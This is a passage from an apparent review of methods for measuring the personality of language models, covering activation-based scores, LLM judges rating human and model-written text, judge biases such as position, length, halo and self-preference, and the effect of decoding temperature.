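Shao and colleagues also tried a second prompt that was worded almost the same as the first. For example, one prompt used "decide how accurately it describes you" where the other used "indicate how accurately it describes you". Scores from GPT-5.4 and its smaller version barely changed, while scores from some other models changed more. Shao and colleagues ran the second round two months after the first, so updates to the models may have contributed to the changes.

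### Reading the trait from activations

A possible remedy is to rely less on the answers and look inside the model. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. For each trait, their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a set of open questions three times: instructed to show the trait strongly, instructed to show its opposite, and with a neutral instruction.
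2. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100. The averages, s_pos and s_neg, serve as the ends of a scale.
3. The researchers average the activations for each set of answers, which gives three points: h_pos, h_neg and h_neu.
4. They draw a line from h_neg to h_pos and find how far along it the neutral point lies.

The position on the line is a projection, where · is the dot product:

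w = (h_neu − h_neg)·(h_pos − h_neg) / |h_pos − h_neg|²

The model's score is s_neg + w(s_pos − s_neg), where w is restricted to between 0 and 1. If the judge's averages are s_neg = 10 and s_pos = 90, and the neutral point lies 40% of the way along the line (w = 0.4), the model scores 42.

Ma and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with ten sets of questions and ten sets of role-play instructions. Scores from their method had the smallest standard deviation for every trait and model. When they changed the questions for Qwen-2.5-7B, its extraversion score varied by 2.5 points out of 100, compared with 15.3 when the judge scored open answers directly and 10.5 to 12.8 on two questionnaires. For agreeableness, their method barely improved on the judge (0.68 against 0.69). If anything, the comparison with the questionnaires is biased against the new method, because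 the researchers replaced the open questions altogether but only reworded the questionnaire items.

A small standard deviation is useful only if the scores also separate the models, since a method that gave every model 50 would have a standard deviation of zero. A rough measure of separation is the gap between the highest and lowest of the three models' scores, divided by the average standard deviation. For extraversion under changed questions, this ratio is 5.4 for the activation method and 1.5 for the judge, a clear improvement. For neuroticism, the activation method's ratio is slightly lower than the judge's (4.0 versus 4.6) because its scores for the three models are also much closer together.

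Ma and colleagues validated the method only for stability and didn't check it against human ratings or behaviour, so the levels it produces are hard to interpret. Llama-3-8B's neuroticism came out at 32 with the activation method, 12 with the judge, and 31 and 43 on the two questionnaires, and the experiment doesn't show which is closest to the truth. A judge's bias can still affect the results through the two ends of the scale. The method also assumes that neutral behaviour lies roughly on a straight line between two role-played extremes. It needs access to activations, which companies don't provide when they offer their models only through an online interface.

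## How well judges read personality from human writing

A judge's accuracy is easiest to test on text written by people, because the writers can also fill in a questionnaire, have a clinical interview and report what they did that day. Researchers can then compare the judge's score with information from outside the text.

### Streams of thought and video diaries

The most encouraging test is *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, by Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026. Seven commercial models scored the Big Five from the words of more than 160 people, with no extra training for the task (zero-shot). People in one sample said whatever came to mind, and those in the other recorded short daily video diaries. According to *Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan news release about the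 study, each model had to answer personality questions the way the person would.

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) reports that the scores for the streams of thought correlated at 0.415 with people's self-reports. The scores were also related to daily behaviour and mental health.

The average score across models agreed with self-report better than individual models did. If each of m judges correlates at r with self-report, and the judges correlate at q with one another, then

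correlation of the average = r·√m / √(1 + (m − 1)·q)

With invented values of r = 0.36 and q = 0.7, seven judges reach 0.42. An unlimited number would reach only 0.43, because the judges share some of their errors.

The study did not collect ratings from family or friends. The university's release opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do, but that comparison rests on figures from other research, which vary. In John and colleagues' data, self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.55, higher than the judges achieved. It is still impressive that a model can come close to an acquaintance after reading so little.

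Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, reused the diary sample to study psychological problems. The 108 participants spent about a minute a day describing the day's most significant event, including how they behaved and felt. They recorded an average of 15 diaries each, totalling about 1,800 words per person. Six models at temperature 0 rated every transcript from 0 to 100 on five domains: negative affectivity (close to neuroticism), detachment, antagonism, disinhibition and anankastia (rigid, excessive self-control).

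People's average judged scores correlated at 0.42 with their average daily self-reports, with a range of 0.32 to 0.61 across the domains. With 108 people, this correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.56. The judged scores agreed less with a questionnaire participants had filled in before the diaries began (0.28). The judges therefore captured how people saw themselves during those weeks better than how they saw themselves in general.

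The judges could also follow changes from day to day. When someone's self-report was higher than usual for them, the judged score tended to be higher too, with an average correlation of 0.28. This is lower than the correlation of 0.42 between people, but in one respect it is more convincing, because a judge who guessed a speaker's age or occupation and applied a stereotype could get some agreement between people without detecting how the same speaker changed from one day to the next.

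Clinical interviews provided a check independent of self-report questionnaires. The judged scores correlated with the interviewers' ratings at 0.54 for negative affectivity, 0.32 for disinhibition and 0.28 for detachment. The correlations for antagonism and anankastia were below 0.15, but the participants' own daily reports did no better. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't volunteer their immoral or impulsive behaviour when describing their day, but will admit to it when asked. Disagreeable behaviour is therefore particularly easy to miss for a judge who sees only what people choose to disclose.

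### Why untuned models came last in another study

Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, scored a large set of written answers with several methods and compared the scores with self-reports. All the methods showed some validity. Fine-tuned models, which had received further training on texts paired with known scores, had the best psychometric performance, and zero-shot models had the worst.

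Wright and colleagues found that zero-shot scores matched or exceeded benchmarks from purpose-built models. This is compatible with the result of the fine-tuning study because the comparisons differ. Wigler and colleagues list earlier results for fine-tuned models, including 0.37 for one trained on over 58,000 interview responses and about 0.40 for one trained on life stories. These were older and smaller language models working on other texts. A modern chatbot can match them without fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned modern model does better. Wigler and colleagues put the best correlation in the fine-tuning study at 0.53, among 904 people.

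The instructions given to writers also matter. Chawota and colleagues found that questions designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones, because the answers contained more information about that trait. Results are weaker for social media posts, which people don't write to reveal a trait. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* reports correlations from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness, even after averaging two models' scores over two years of Facebook activity and correcting for error in the self-reports. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), five models classified writers as high or low on each trait from essays, Facebook updates or Reddit posts. None beat the best systems that predate large language models, though four of the five were small.

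The largest differences depend on the criterion, the measure against which researchers check the score. When Chawota and colleagues trained models to predict ratings of the texts themselves, the average correlation rose to 0.83, so a trained model can estimate quite accurately what a reader would conclude from a text. Much of the remaining disagreement with self-report probably arises because the text reveals only part of someone's personality, or because the person's self-description is wrong.

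Agreement is similarly high when judges' ratings are checked against a person's reputation. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) compared ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures with the combined ratings of 600 people. The model's training data probably included many descriptions of these figures, and the human raters also knew them by reputation.

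| Study | Material | Criterion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* | Facebook activity | Self-report | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | Video diaries | Earlier questionnaire | 0.28 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | Video diaries | Daily self-reports | 0.42 |
| Wright and colleagues | Streams of thought | Self-report | 0.415 |
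| Chawota and colleagues, fine-tuned on self-reports | Written answers | Self-report | 0.53 |
| Chawota and colleagues, trained on ratings of the texts | Written answers | Ratings of the texts | 0.83 |
| Cao and Kosinski | Public figures | Combined human ratings | 0.76 to 0.87 |

A judge can also be accurate simply because writers state their personality in the text. PsyPost describes a study in which some models did well by spotting writers' mentions of their own personality type, and did worse once the researchers removed those mentions. Judged questionnaires may have the same problem, because the subject model writes sentences such as "I'm generally talkative".

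Predicting later outcomes is a tougher test, and the result can depend on the judging prompt. Stallman and Haeffel (2025), in *A paper-and-pencil questionnaire outperforms GPT for measuring cognitive vulnerability to depression*, used GPT to score 930 people's explanations of bad events and predict changes in their depressive symptoms. Only 2 of 30 scoring prompts gave reliable predictions, and these were no better than the questionnaire's. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 30 useless prompts would produce 1.5 apparent successes on average, so a researcher who tried many prompts and reported only the best one could easily mistake a chance result for evidence of validity.

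### People and chatbots rating each other's self-descriptions

Unlike these studies, Koerner, Osterholz and Egloff's November 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports* had the same judges rate both people and models. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Chatbots with personality?*, 70 people and seven models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5, filled in questionnaires and answered open questions in German about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Each model answered ten times, making 140 texts in all. Ten people and six chatbots then rated the writers' personalities from the texts.

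The chatbots rated the human authors higher than the human raters did on some traits, including openness and self-esteem. The human raters scored the models' texts higher than the human texts on every trait, especially emotional stability. The university's account gives the direction of these differences but no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much they would matter in practice. Only seven models produced the 70 model-written texts, and a different selection of models might have changed the gap between the scores for model and human texts.

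The higher ratings for openness mean that judged scores and human ratings are not interchangeable, but they don't show which group of raters was wrong. Human raters may, for example, underestimate how open a stranger is.

The human raters' impression of the models is also hard to interpret. They correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a text 83% of the time, while the chatbots did so 67% of the time, and they mentioned length and stilted or technical language as clues. A rater who suspects that a machine wrote a text may rate the author as emotionally stable because they expect machines to be calm. But the models also scored as more emotionally stable than the people on the questionnaire, so the raters may have read the texts correctly.

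### Does the accuracy carry over to text written by models?

A judge learns from human writing which features go with which traits, and those links may not hold for a chatbot. Warmth in a person's diary is informative because many other people write less warmly. But Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes models' usual voice as narrow, agreeable and mildly positive, so warmth in a chatbot's answer may be a default style that appears regardless of how the model later behaves.

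In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), language models rewrote texts by people whose traits were known. The rewriting removed or altered features that reflect the writer's traits, and made those traits harder, though not impossible, to predict. Since the writers hadn't changed, the loss came from the model's style.

Differences in level cause a separate problem. Suppose a judge scores people too high by an amount d_human and models too high by d_model. When it compares the two groups,

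measured difference = true difference + (d_model − d_human)

If the judge overrates people's agreeableness by 0.2 points and models' by 0.6, models will appear 0.4 points more agreeable than equally agreeable people. A high correlation between the judge's ratings and people's self-reports does not show how large either error is.

Even correlations may shrink if models resemble one another, as Zierahn and colleagues found with questionnaires, so a judge that is good enough at telling people apart could still rank chatbots poorly. For example, if a judge's scores correlate at 0.42 with a trait among people, the same judge with the same typical error would achieve about 0.23 in a group that varies only half as much on the trait.

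The hardest problem is deciding what counts as the right answer. A person's self-report draws on years of experience outside the text, but a model's self-report comes from the same system that wrote the text. The model's self-report and its text can therefore agree because they share a bias towards flattering descriptions. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) also warn that a chatbot's self-report may not match how people perceive the chatbot.

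Wigler and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model a known personality. They took the questionnaire scores of 290 real people on the HEXACO, a six-trait relative of the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. The test had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's scores, along with some biographical facts, into a description of about 1,000 words.
2. GPT-4.1 played that person in a 24-part interview about their life.
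3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saw only the interview, filled in the 60-item questionnaire for the person.

The recovered scores correlated with the original ones at 0.75 on average, ranging from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. Scoring the descriptions directly gave 0.88, so the life stories kept most of the information. Two other models matched the stories to the right personality description out of five about 79% of the time, with biographical details removed from the descriptions.

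This is good evidence that a judge can recognise a persona in model-written text, but it doesn't show that judges read models better than they read people. Wigler and colleagues warn against comparing 0.75 with the results for human writing, because the model writing the text was given a detailed description of the personality to express.

Nine of ten features of the stories, such as warmth and humour, also correlated with the same features in the real people's conversations. This links the stories to behaviour outside the test, but some of the similarity may be due to the biographical facts in the descriptions, which came from transcripts of the participants' conversations.

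Researchers can't use a known persona to validate scores for a chatbot's default character. Wigler and colleagues also had models write life stories with no persona, but a judge's score for such a story reflects both the writing model's habits and the judge's own bias. Researchers can't separate the two from the score alone.

To justify the transfer, researchers would need texts from many models at their default settings, mixed with human-written texts on the same tasks. Raters who didn't know which were which could then show whether the judge's errors differ between the two groups. Researchers would have to remove stylistic clues as far as possible, since people often recognise a model's writing. The judge's scores should also predict something that no judge has rated, in tasks other than the ones that produced the texts. For agreeableness, that could be how often a model abandons a correct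 answer when a user objects. Researchers would have to specify the expected relation in advance, because giving in to a mistaken user could count as either agreeable or unreliable.

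## How judges' scores go wrong: an audit of eight judges

The same text can get a different score when a researcher presents it differently or replaces the judge with a newer model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges for such problems. Four were Qwen3 models from Alibaba with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of M2, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The design therefore covers upgrading a judge to a larger model and to a newer one.

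None of the four datasets is about personality, so applying the results to trait scores takes some inference. In three, the judge picks the better of two answers, and accuracy is how often its pick matches the human verdict. The fourth, Judge's Verdict, is closer to most personality scoring because the judge rates one answer at a time on a three-level scale.

| Dataset | Material | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
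|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 deliberately difficult pairs | 0.463 | 0.678 | 0.900 |
| PandaLM | 894 pairs | 0.779 | 0.769 | 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 pairs | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 single answers | 0.595 | 0.530 | 0.680 |

(The last column includes two models from other companies that served as a comparison.)

Using a larger model or a newer release did not reliably improve judging. After correction for the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters made a significant difference, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 0.022 on the paired datasets, well within the range expected by chance. No judge came first on every dataset, so a good result on a general benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will rate extraversion well.

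### The order of answers and items

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and counting how often it picks a different answer. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B changed its pick for 32.0% of pairs, and the MiniMax releases changed theirs for 11.7 to 14.7%.

Judges that flipped more often tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges. This is partly arithmetic, since a judge that flips must be wrong in one of the two orders. The correlation also comes from a single dataset.

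Flips can be far more common when the answers are open-ended. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight model families in *Who Judges Matters* and found that judges flipped on 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma 2 on 78.8%. Random inconsistency can't explain rates that high, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently, flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A judge that ignored the content would have to choose the first answer about 88% of the time to match Gemma 2's rate.

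The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict flips. This cancels the preference for a position, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. With Gemma, nearly four-fifths of the comparisons would become ties.

Researchers who use pairwise judging for personality, as Cho and colleagues did with their dialogues, can apply this remedy directly. Pointwise judging has no second answer to swap, but order may still matter when the judge reads many items in one call, as GPT-4 did in Hoppe and colleagues' procedure. This is an inference from other tasks, and neither study tested it. Shuffling the items between several calls would spread any order effect across all the items but not remove it. Rating each item in its own call would remove it, but would take 44 calls instead of one.

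### Long answers and untidy layout

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to reward an answer for being long. Yang and colleagues tested for it by padding answers with a fixed string of harmless, generic text. They measured a bias of 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax releases.

Padding is a clean test of bias toward length because it adds nothing of value. Outside such tests, longer answers are often better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges with human raters on more than 5,000 answers. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the relation practically disappeared once the analysis controlled for the human scores. Either the longer answers deserved their scores or people and judges share a bias toward length.

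Some direct evidence comes from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, in which three judges and 151 people rated chatbot answers on five traits specific to language models, including verbosity, meaning unrequested elaboration. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count and the human ratings at only 0.44, but most of this gap may come from the small number of human ratings rather than from a length bias in the judges. The human averages had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for that noise by dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 raises their correlation to 0.79. The judges' ratings of responsiveness, a broader trait, correlated at no more than 0.16 with length, formatting or exclamation marks. This makes it less likely that judges reward such features whatever trait they are rating, although nobody in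 the study rated the Big Five.

Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, instruct the judge to ignore length. For extraversion, this could remove real evidence, because talkative people say more. Asking for answers of similar length avoids the problem, but then the test can't use length to measure talkativeness.

Layout can also matter. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool from RAND, an American research organisation, that stress-tests judges. The tool changes a text in ways that should not affect the score, such as adding blank lines, indenting, paraphrasing, lengthening or shortening. It also rewrites texts so that the correct verdict reverses, writes new texts for each level of a scale, and submits identical texts repeatedly. The result of each test is the percentage of verdicts that match the expected one.

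The tests used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. On school essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges matched the expected score for 60% of paraphrased essays, but for only 35 to 53% of essays with altered spacing or indentation. Layout changes also disrupted judging more than paraphrasing did on a benchmark of harmful requests, but less on a benchmark about national security. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, did best overall.

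Dev and colleagues conclude that judges are more sensitive to formatting than to wording, but the essay results support this only weakly. In the repeat test, where the essay stayed the same, the judges matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time, so they may have disagreed with that score from the start. Each test also used only about ten texts, and five matches out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76%. The tool is more useful than these first results because researchers can run the same tests on a personality judge with many more answers.

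### The scale and where a judge sits on it

Granularity is the number of steps on a rating scale. A judge is sensitive to granularity if, for example, it ranks one answer above another on a five-point scale but below it on a ten-point scale. Yang and colleagues found that the stronger judges were less sensitive, but they give no figures and don't describe how they changed the scale.

The harness results suggest that finer scales are harder to use. The four judges averaged 37 to 53% accuracy on the six-point essays and 61 to 79% on two benchmarks with mostly yes-or-no verdicts. Much of that difference is unavoidable, since guessing would be right 17% of the time with six options and 50% with two. A score one point off also counts as wrong. A BFI judge with five options faces the same difficulty, but its small errors partly cancel out when the scorer averages eight or ten items.

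Errors in one direction don't cancel out. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The judges ranked the essays about equally well, and their scores correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56. But the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below. Scaled to the BFI's range of 1 to 5, this 219-point spread would be almost 0.9 points, several times the 0.2-point gap between two chatbots in the earlier example.

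This spread comes from essays and may be smaller for trait ratings. If it is similar, two research groups with different judges can't compare their scores, even when both judges correlate well with people. Within one study, a constant error doesn't affect comparisons between models as long as the judge stays the same, but keeping it the same can be difficult with commercial models. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points, equivalent to about half a point on the BFI. A group that tested a chatbot before and after such an update to the judge could mistake the change in scoring for a change in the chatbot's personality.

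Zhang and colleagues' judge had written anchors for every item, describing what each score means. Anchors probably reduce disagreement between judges, but they don't remove it. Sunkavalli's judges all had the same official rubric and still differed by 219 points. Anchors can also introduce their own effects. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies three features of the prompt that can shift a score: the order of the rubric, the labels for the scores and the score attached to a reference answer. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

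A judge may also be too severe at one end of the scale and too lenient at the other. Psychologists call the habit of avoiding both ends central tendency, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines it in clinical ratings, where mistakes about extreme cases matter most. In Sunkavalli's English essays, the judges squeezed the scores together on two of four essay sets and stretched them on another. For a personality judge, squeezing would make a very introverted and a very extraverted persona look more alike than they are, and adding a constant to every score can't correct that.

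### Carry-over from one trait to another

When a judge scores several qualities of the same text, its overall impression can affect every score, which is called the halo effect. A judge that finds a writer likeable might give higher scores for conscientiousness and emotional stability as well as agreeableness. The five traits would then look more closely related than they are.

Sunkavalli's judges rated each essay on five skills, and the five ratings correlated with each other more than the quality of the essays could explain. Human raters also show this halo effect. When judges and two trained people rated the same English essays, one of the people showed a halo effect at least as strong as any judge's.

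Scoring each skill in a separate call roughly halved the effect, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16 across six inexpensive judges. A personality study can likewise use one call per trait. Some carry-over will remain because the judge still reads the same likeable text in every call. Some of the correlation may be real, and the judge's scores alone can't show how much.

### Judges that favour text like their own

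Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own text, and often text from related models too. It is hard to measure because a model's text may deserve the high score. Awuni and colleagues had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than the others. But Qwen also wrote the best answers, and the other judges favored them too, so this gap alone doesn't show self-preference.

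A fair comparison has different judges score the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the difference averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. No judge rated its own text, so this is a preference for text from other models in the same family. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers hardly changed the result.

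Predictability may explain part of the judges' preference for relatives' answers. The judges typically gave each token in a relative's answer a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other answers. Controlling for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because another feature could make a text both easier to predict and more appealing.

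These were pairwise judgments, and the effect appears to be weaker in pointwise scoring. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated it with a regression whose main terms, for a single judge, are:

judge's score = a + β · human score + γ · (1 if the text is the judge's own, otherwise 0)

Here a is the judge's general leniency, β is how closely it follows the human scores, and γ is the extra credit it gives its own text. For example, if a = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, a text that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the judge that wrote it and 0.40 if another model wrote it. The measured effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers by roughly 0.02, on a scale where most scores lay between 0.90 and 1. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly. An effect of 0.02 would be at most 0.1 points on the BFI's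 scale, which is too small to produce an apparent personality but enough to change the order of chatbots with nearly equal scores.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found self-preference to be much stronger in pairwise judging. Yet it persisted when a program could check the right answer, such as whether a text contains commas. When a text had failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it was their own. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality and for differences between judges. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task.

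None of these studies measured whether judges favour related models in personality ratings, where it is less clear what favouring a model would mean. A judge might rate related models towards the more desirable end of each trait, or it might treat their style as normal and rate them near the middle. Of the tests described so far, Zheng and colleagues' is the most exposed to this bias, because GPT-4-Turbo rated its own answers.

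Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a judge from another model family. In the study of 25 models, no judge rated its own provider's models. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) compared nine chatbots on 144 traits. They left out the later GLM models because the judge, GLM-4.5 Air, belongs to that family, but they acknowledge that the judge may still have biased the results.

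A small experiment on personality ratings shows why using a judge from a different model family isn't enough to ensure accurate scores. Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025), in *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, instructed GPT-4o mini to explain the poem "Dover Beach" once as an introvert and once as an extravert. They chose Google's Gemini as the judge to avoid self-preference. It labelled most answers from both versions introverted, although the extraverted version wrote more and used emojis. Its most common reason was that the explanation was detailed. A human expert could recognise the intended personality in most conversations. Gemini may have treated an effect of the task as a sign of personality, since anyone who explains a poem carefully will sound studious. It also had no option to answer that a text showed neither trait.

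### Why more votes add so little

Yang and colleagues tested whether taking a majority vote over several calls to the same judge makes it more accurate. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

Voting was unlikely to help this judge, because it was wrong more often than right. If its votes had been independent, combining five of them would have reduced its accuracy to 0.43. Voting is also limited more generally because judges tend to repeat their mistakes. The correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

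Yang and colleagues model this by letting the judge's chance of being right vary between questions. With a high correlation, the judge is almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on others. For a judge with an accuracy of 80%, the formula gives:

| Votes | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if errors correlate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.5% |
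| 5 | 94.2% | 80.7% |

The model predicted the accuracy of real juries to within 0.02. The same logic applies to averaging repeated trait ratings, such as those from the three calls in Zhang and colleagues' procedure.

Different judges should make more varied mistakes, though the gain is smaller than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

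effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with r = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. Models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors (0.44) than models from different companies. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Agreement between judges, such as Zhang and colleagues found when they replaced theirs, is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

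Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the whole panel on every dataset. But researchers need human verdicts to identify the best judge, so a mixed panel is still a sensible choice when they have none. In Pombal and colleagues' test, a panel of judges from five model families was at least as accurate as each of its members, and it reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Both studies used tasks with fairly clear answers. Judges might disagree more about how agreeable a text is, or they might share a stereotype of agreeable writing.

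### Checking the judge against people

Of these remedies, only a sample of human-rated texts can reveal an error all the judges share. It can also correct a judge's severity. In Sunkavalli's test, the typical error of an uncorrected judge was 191 points out of 1,000. Subtracting the judge's average error, estimated from just 10 human-rated essays, reduced this to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Also adjusting for the spread of the judge's scores reduced it to 154. The remaining error came largely from disagreement about individual essays, which no general correction can fix.

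Human ratings of personality can also be unreliable. In the study of 25 models, people agreed only modestly about individual answers, with coefficients of 0.18 to 0.43. Each text therefore needs several raters. If one person's rating has a reliability of 0.3, the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of 0.68. The sample must also include texts from every model under test. Otherwise the correction could miss a judge's bias toward related models, or a misreading that occurs only with one model's style.

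The correction is valid only for the version of the judge that produced the scores. Rescoring a fixed set of texts after each update is an easy way to detect a change. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

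## What greedy decoding does to answers and to judges' scores

Researchers often try to keep scores from varying by using greedy decoding (temperature 0). In a judged questionnaire, they can use it for the subject model, which then gives one fixed answer to each item, for the judge, which then gives one fixed rating to each answer, or for both. Hoppe and colleagues used it only for the judge and ran their subject model at temperature 1.0.

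### One answer from the subject model

A greedy answer doesn't show how probable the other answers were. Suppose that on each of the eight extraversion items, after the reverse-keyed ones are flipped, a model gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.55 and a score of 3 a probability of 0.45. Its trait score is 4.00 under greedy decoding but would average 3.55 over many sampled runs. A second model with the two probabilities swapped gets a greedy score of 3.00 and a sampled average of 3.45. Greedy decoding puts the two models a full point apart, although their sampled averages differ by only 0.10.

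Averaging over items doesn't reduce the error here because every item rounds in the same direction. In a real questionnaire, some items would round up and others down, so the error would usually be smaller.

The same rounding may explain some of the instability that Tosato and colleagues found at temperature 0 when they reordered the questions. If two answers are nearly tied, a slight shift in their probabilities from a new order can change the answer by a whole point. Comparing the probabilities across orders would show how much of the instability comes from near-ties. Reading the probabilities directly would not remove response bias, since Meyer and colleagues found much the same bias when they did so.

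Greedy decoding can miss a model's most probable written answer, because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable sentence. Suppose a model starts its response to "is talkative" with "I" 60% of the time and with "It" 40% of the time. After "I", it divides almost evenly between three sentences, so the likeliest of these has a probability of about 20% overall. After "It", it writes "It depends on the situation" 90% of the time, which makes that answer's overall probability 36%. Greedy decoding always starts with "I", so it never produces this answer, even though it is the model's most common one.

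Sampling avoids these problems, but the average then depends on the temperature. For the item in the first section with a greedy answer of 4, the average answer is 4.04 at a temperature of 1 and 3.72 at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature moves the average towards the midpoint of 3.

### Six models at 21 temperatures

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, measured how trait scores change with temperature. They gave the 60-item BFI-2 to six open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, once at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. (The paper gives the step size as 1, but 21 settings imply steps of 0.1.) They then correlated temperature with each trait score, combining the six models.

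| Trait | Correlation with temperature | Variation explained | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.59 | 35% | Yes |
| Extraversion | 0.50 | 25% | Yes |
| Agreeableness | −0.19 | 3% | No |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 3% | No |
| Openness | 0.02 | 0% | No |

Neuroticism was higher and extraversion lower at lower temperatures. The models differed significantly from one another on every trait except neuroticism, so changes in temperature didn't hide their differences on the other four.

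The evidence for extraversion is weaker than the table suggests. The reported significance levels seem to come from correlations over 21 averages, one per temperature, rather than 126 separate scores. On that basis, the p-value is about 0.005 for neuroticism and 0.02 for extraversion. Only neuroticism would pass a standard correction for testing five traits, which lowers the threshold to 0.01. The correlations also don't show how many points a score moved.

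It is unclear why neuroticism would fall. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou compare this to research in which creative people tend to be more extraverted and less neurotic, but they caution that temperature is not a psychological quantity. The comparison seems weak because a higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more likely, not just creative ones. A drift towards the midpoint of 3 is a simpler explanation, but it would lower neuroticism only in models that started above 3, and most studies find that chatbots score low on neuroticism.

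Scores were fairly stable at temperatures between 0 and 0.5 and became erratic at higher ones. The correlations may therefore come mostly from the higher temperatures, in which case they are little help in choosing between greedy decoding and a low temperature. Each setting was also run only once, so the effect of a temperature can't be separated from chance variation at that temperature.

### The judge's most probable score and its mean score

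A judge that decodes greedily returns the most probable score, which statisticians call the mode. If the researcher can see the probabilities, another option is the mean, in which each score counts in proportion to its probability:

mean score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

Suppose a judge rates two similar answers to the same item:

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Greedy score | Mean score |
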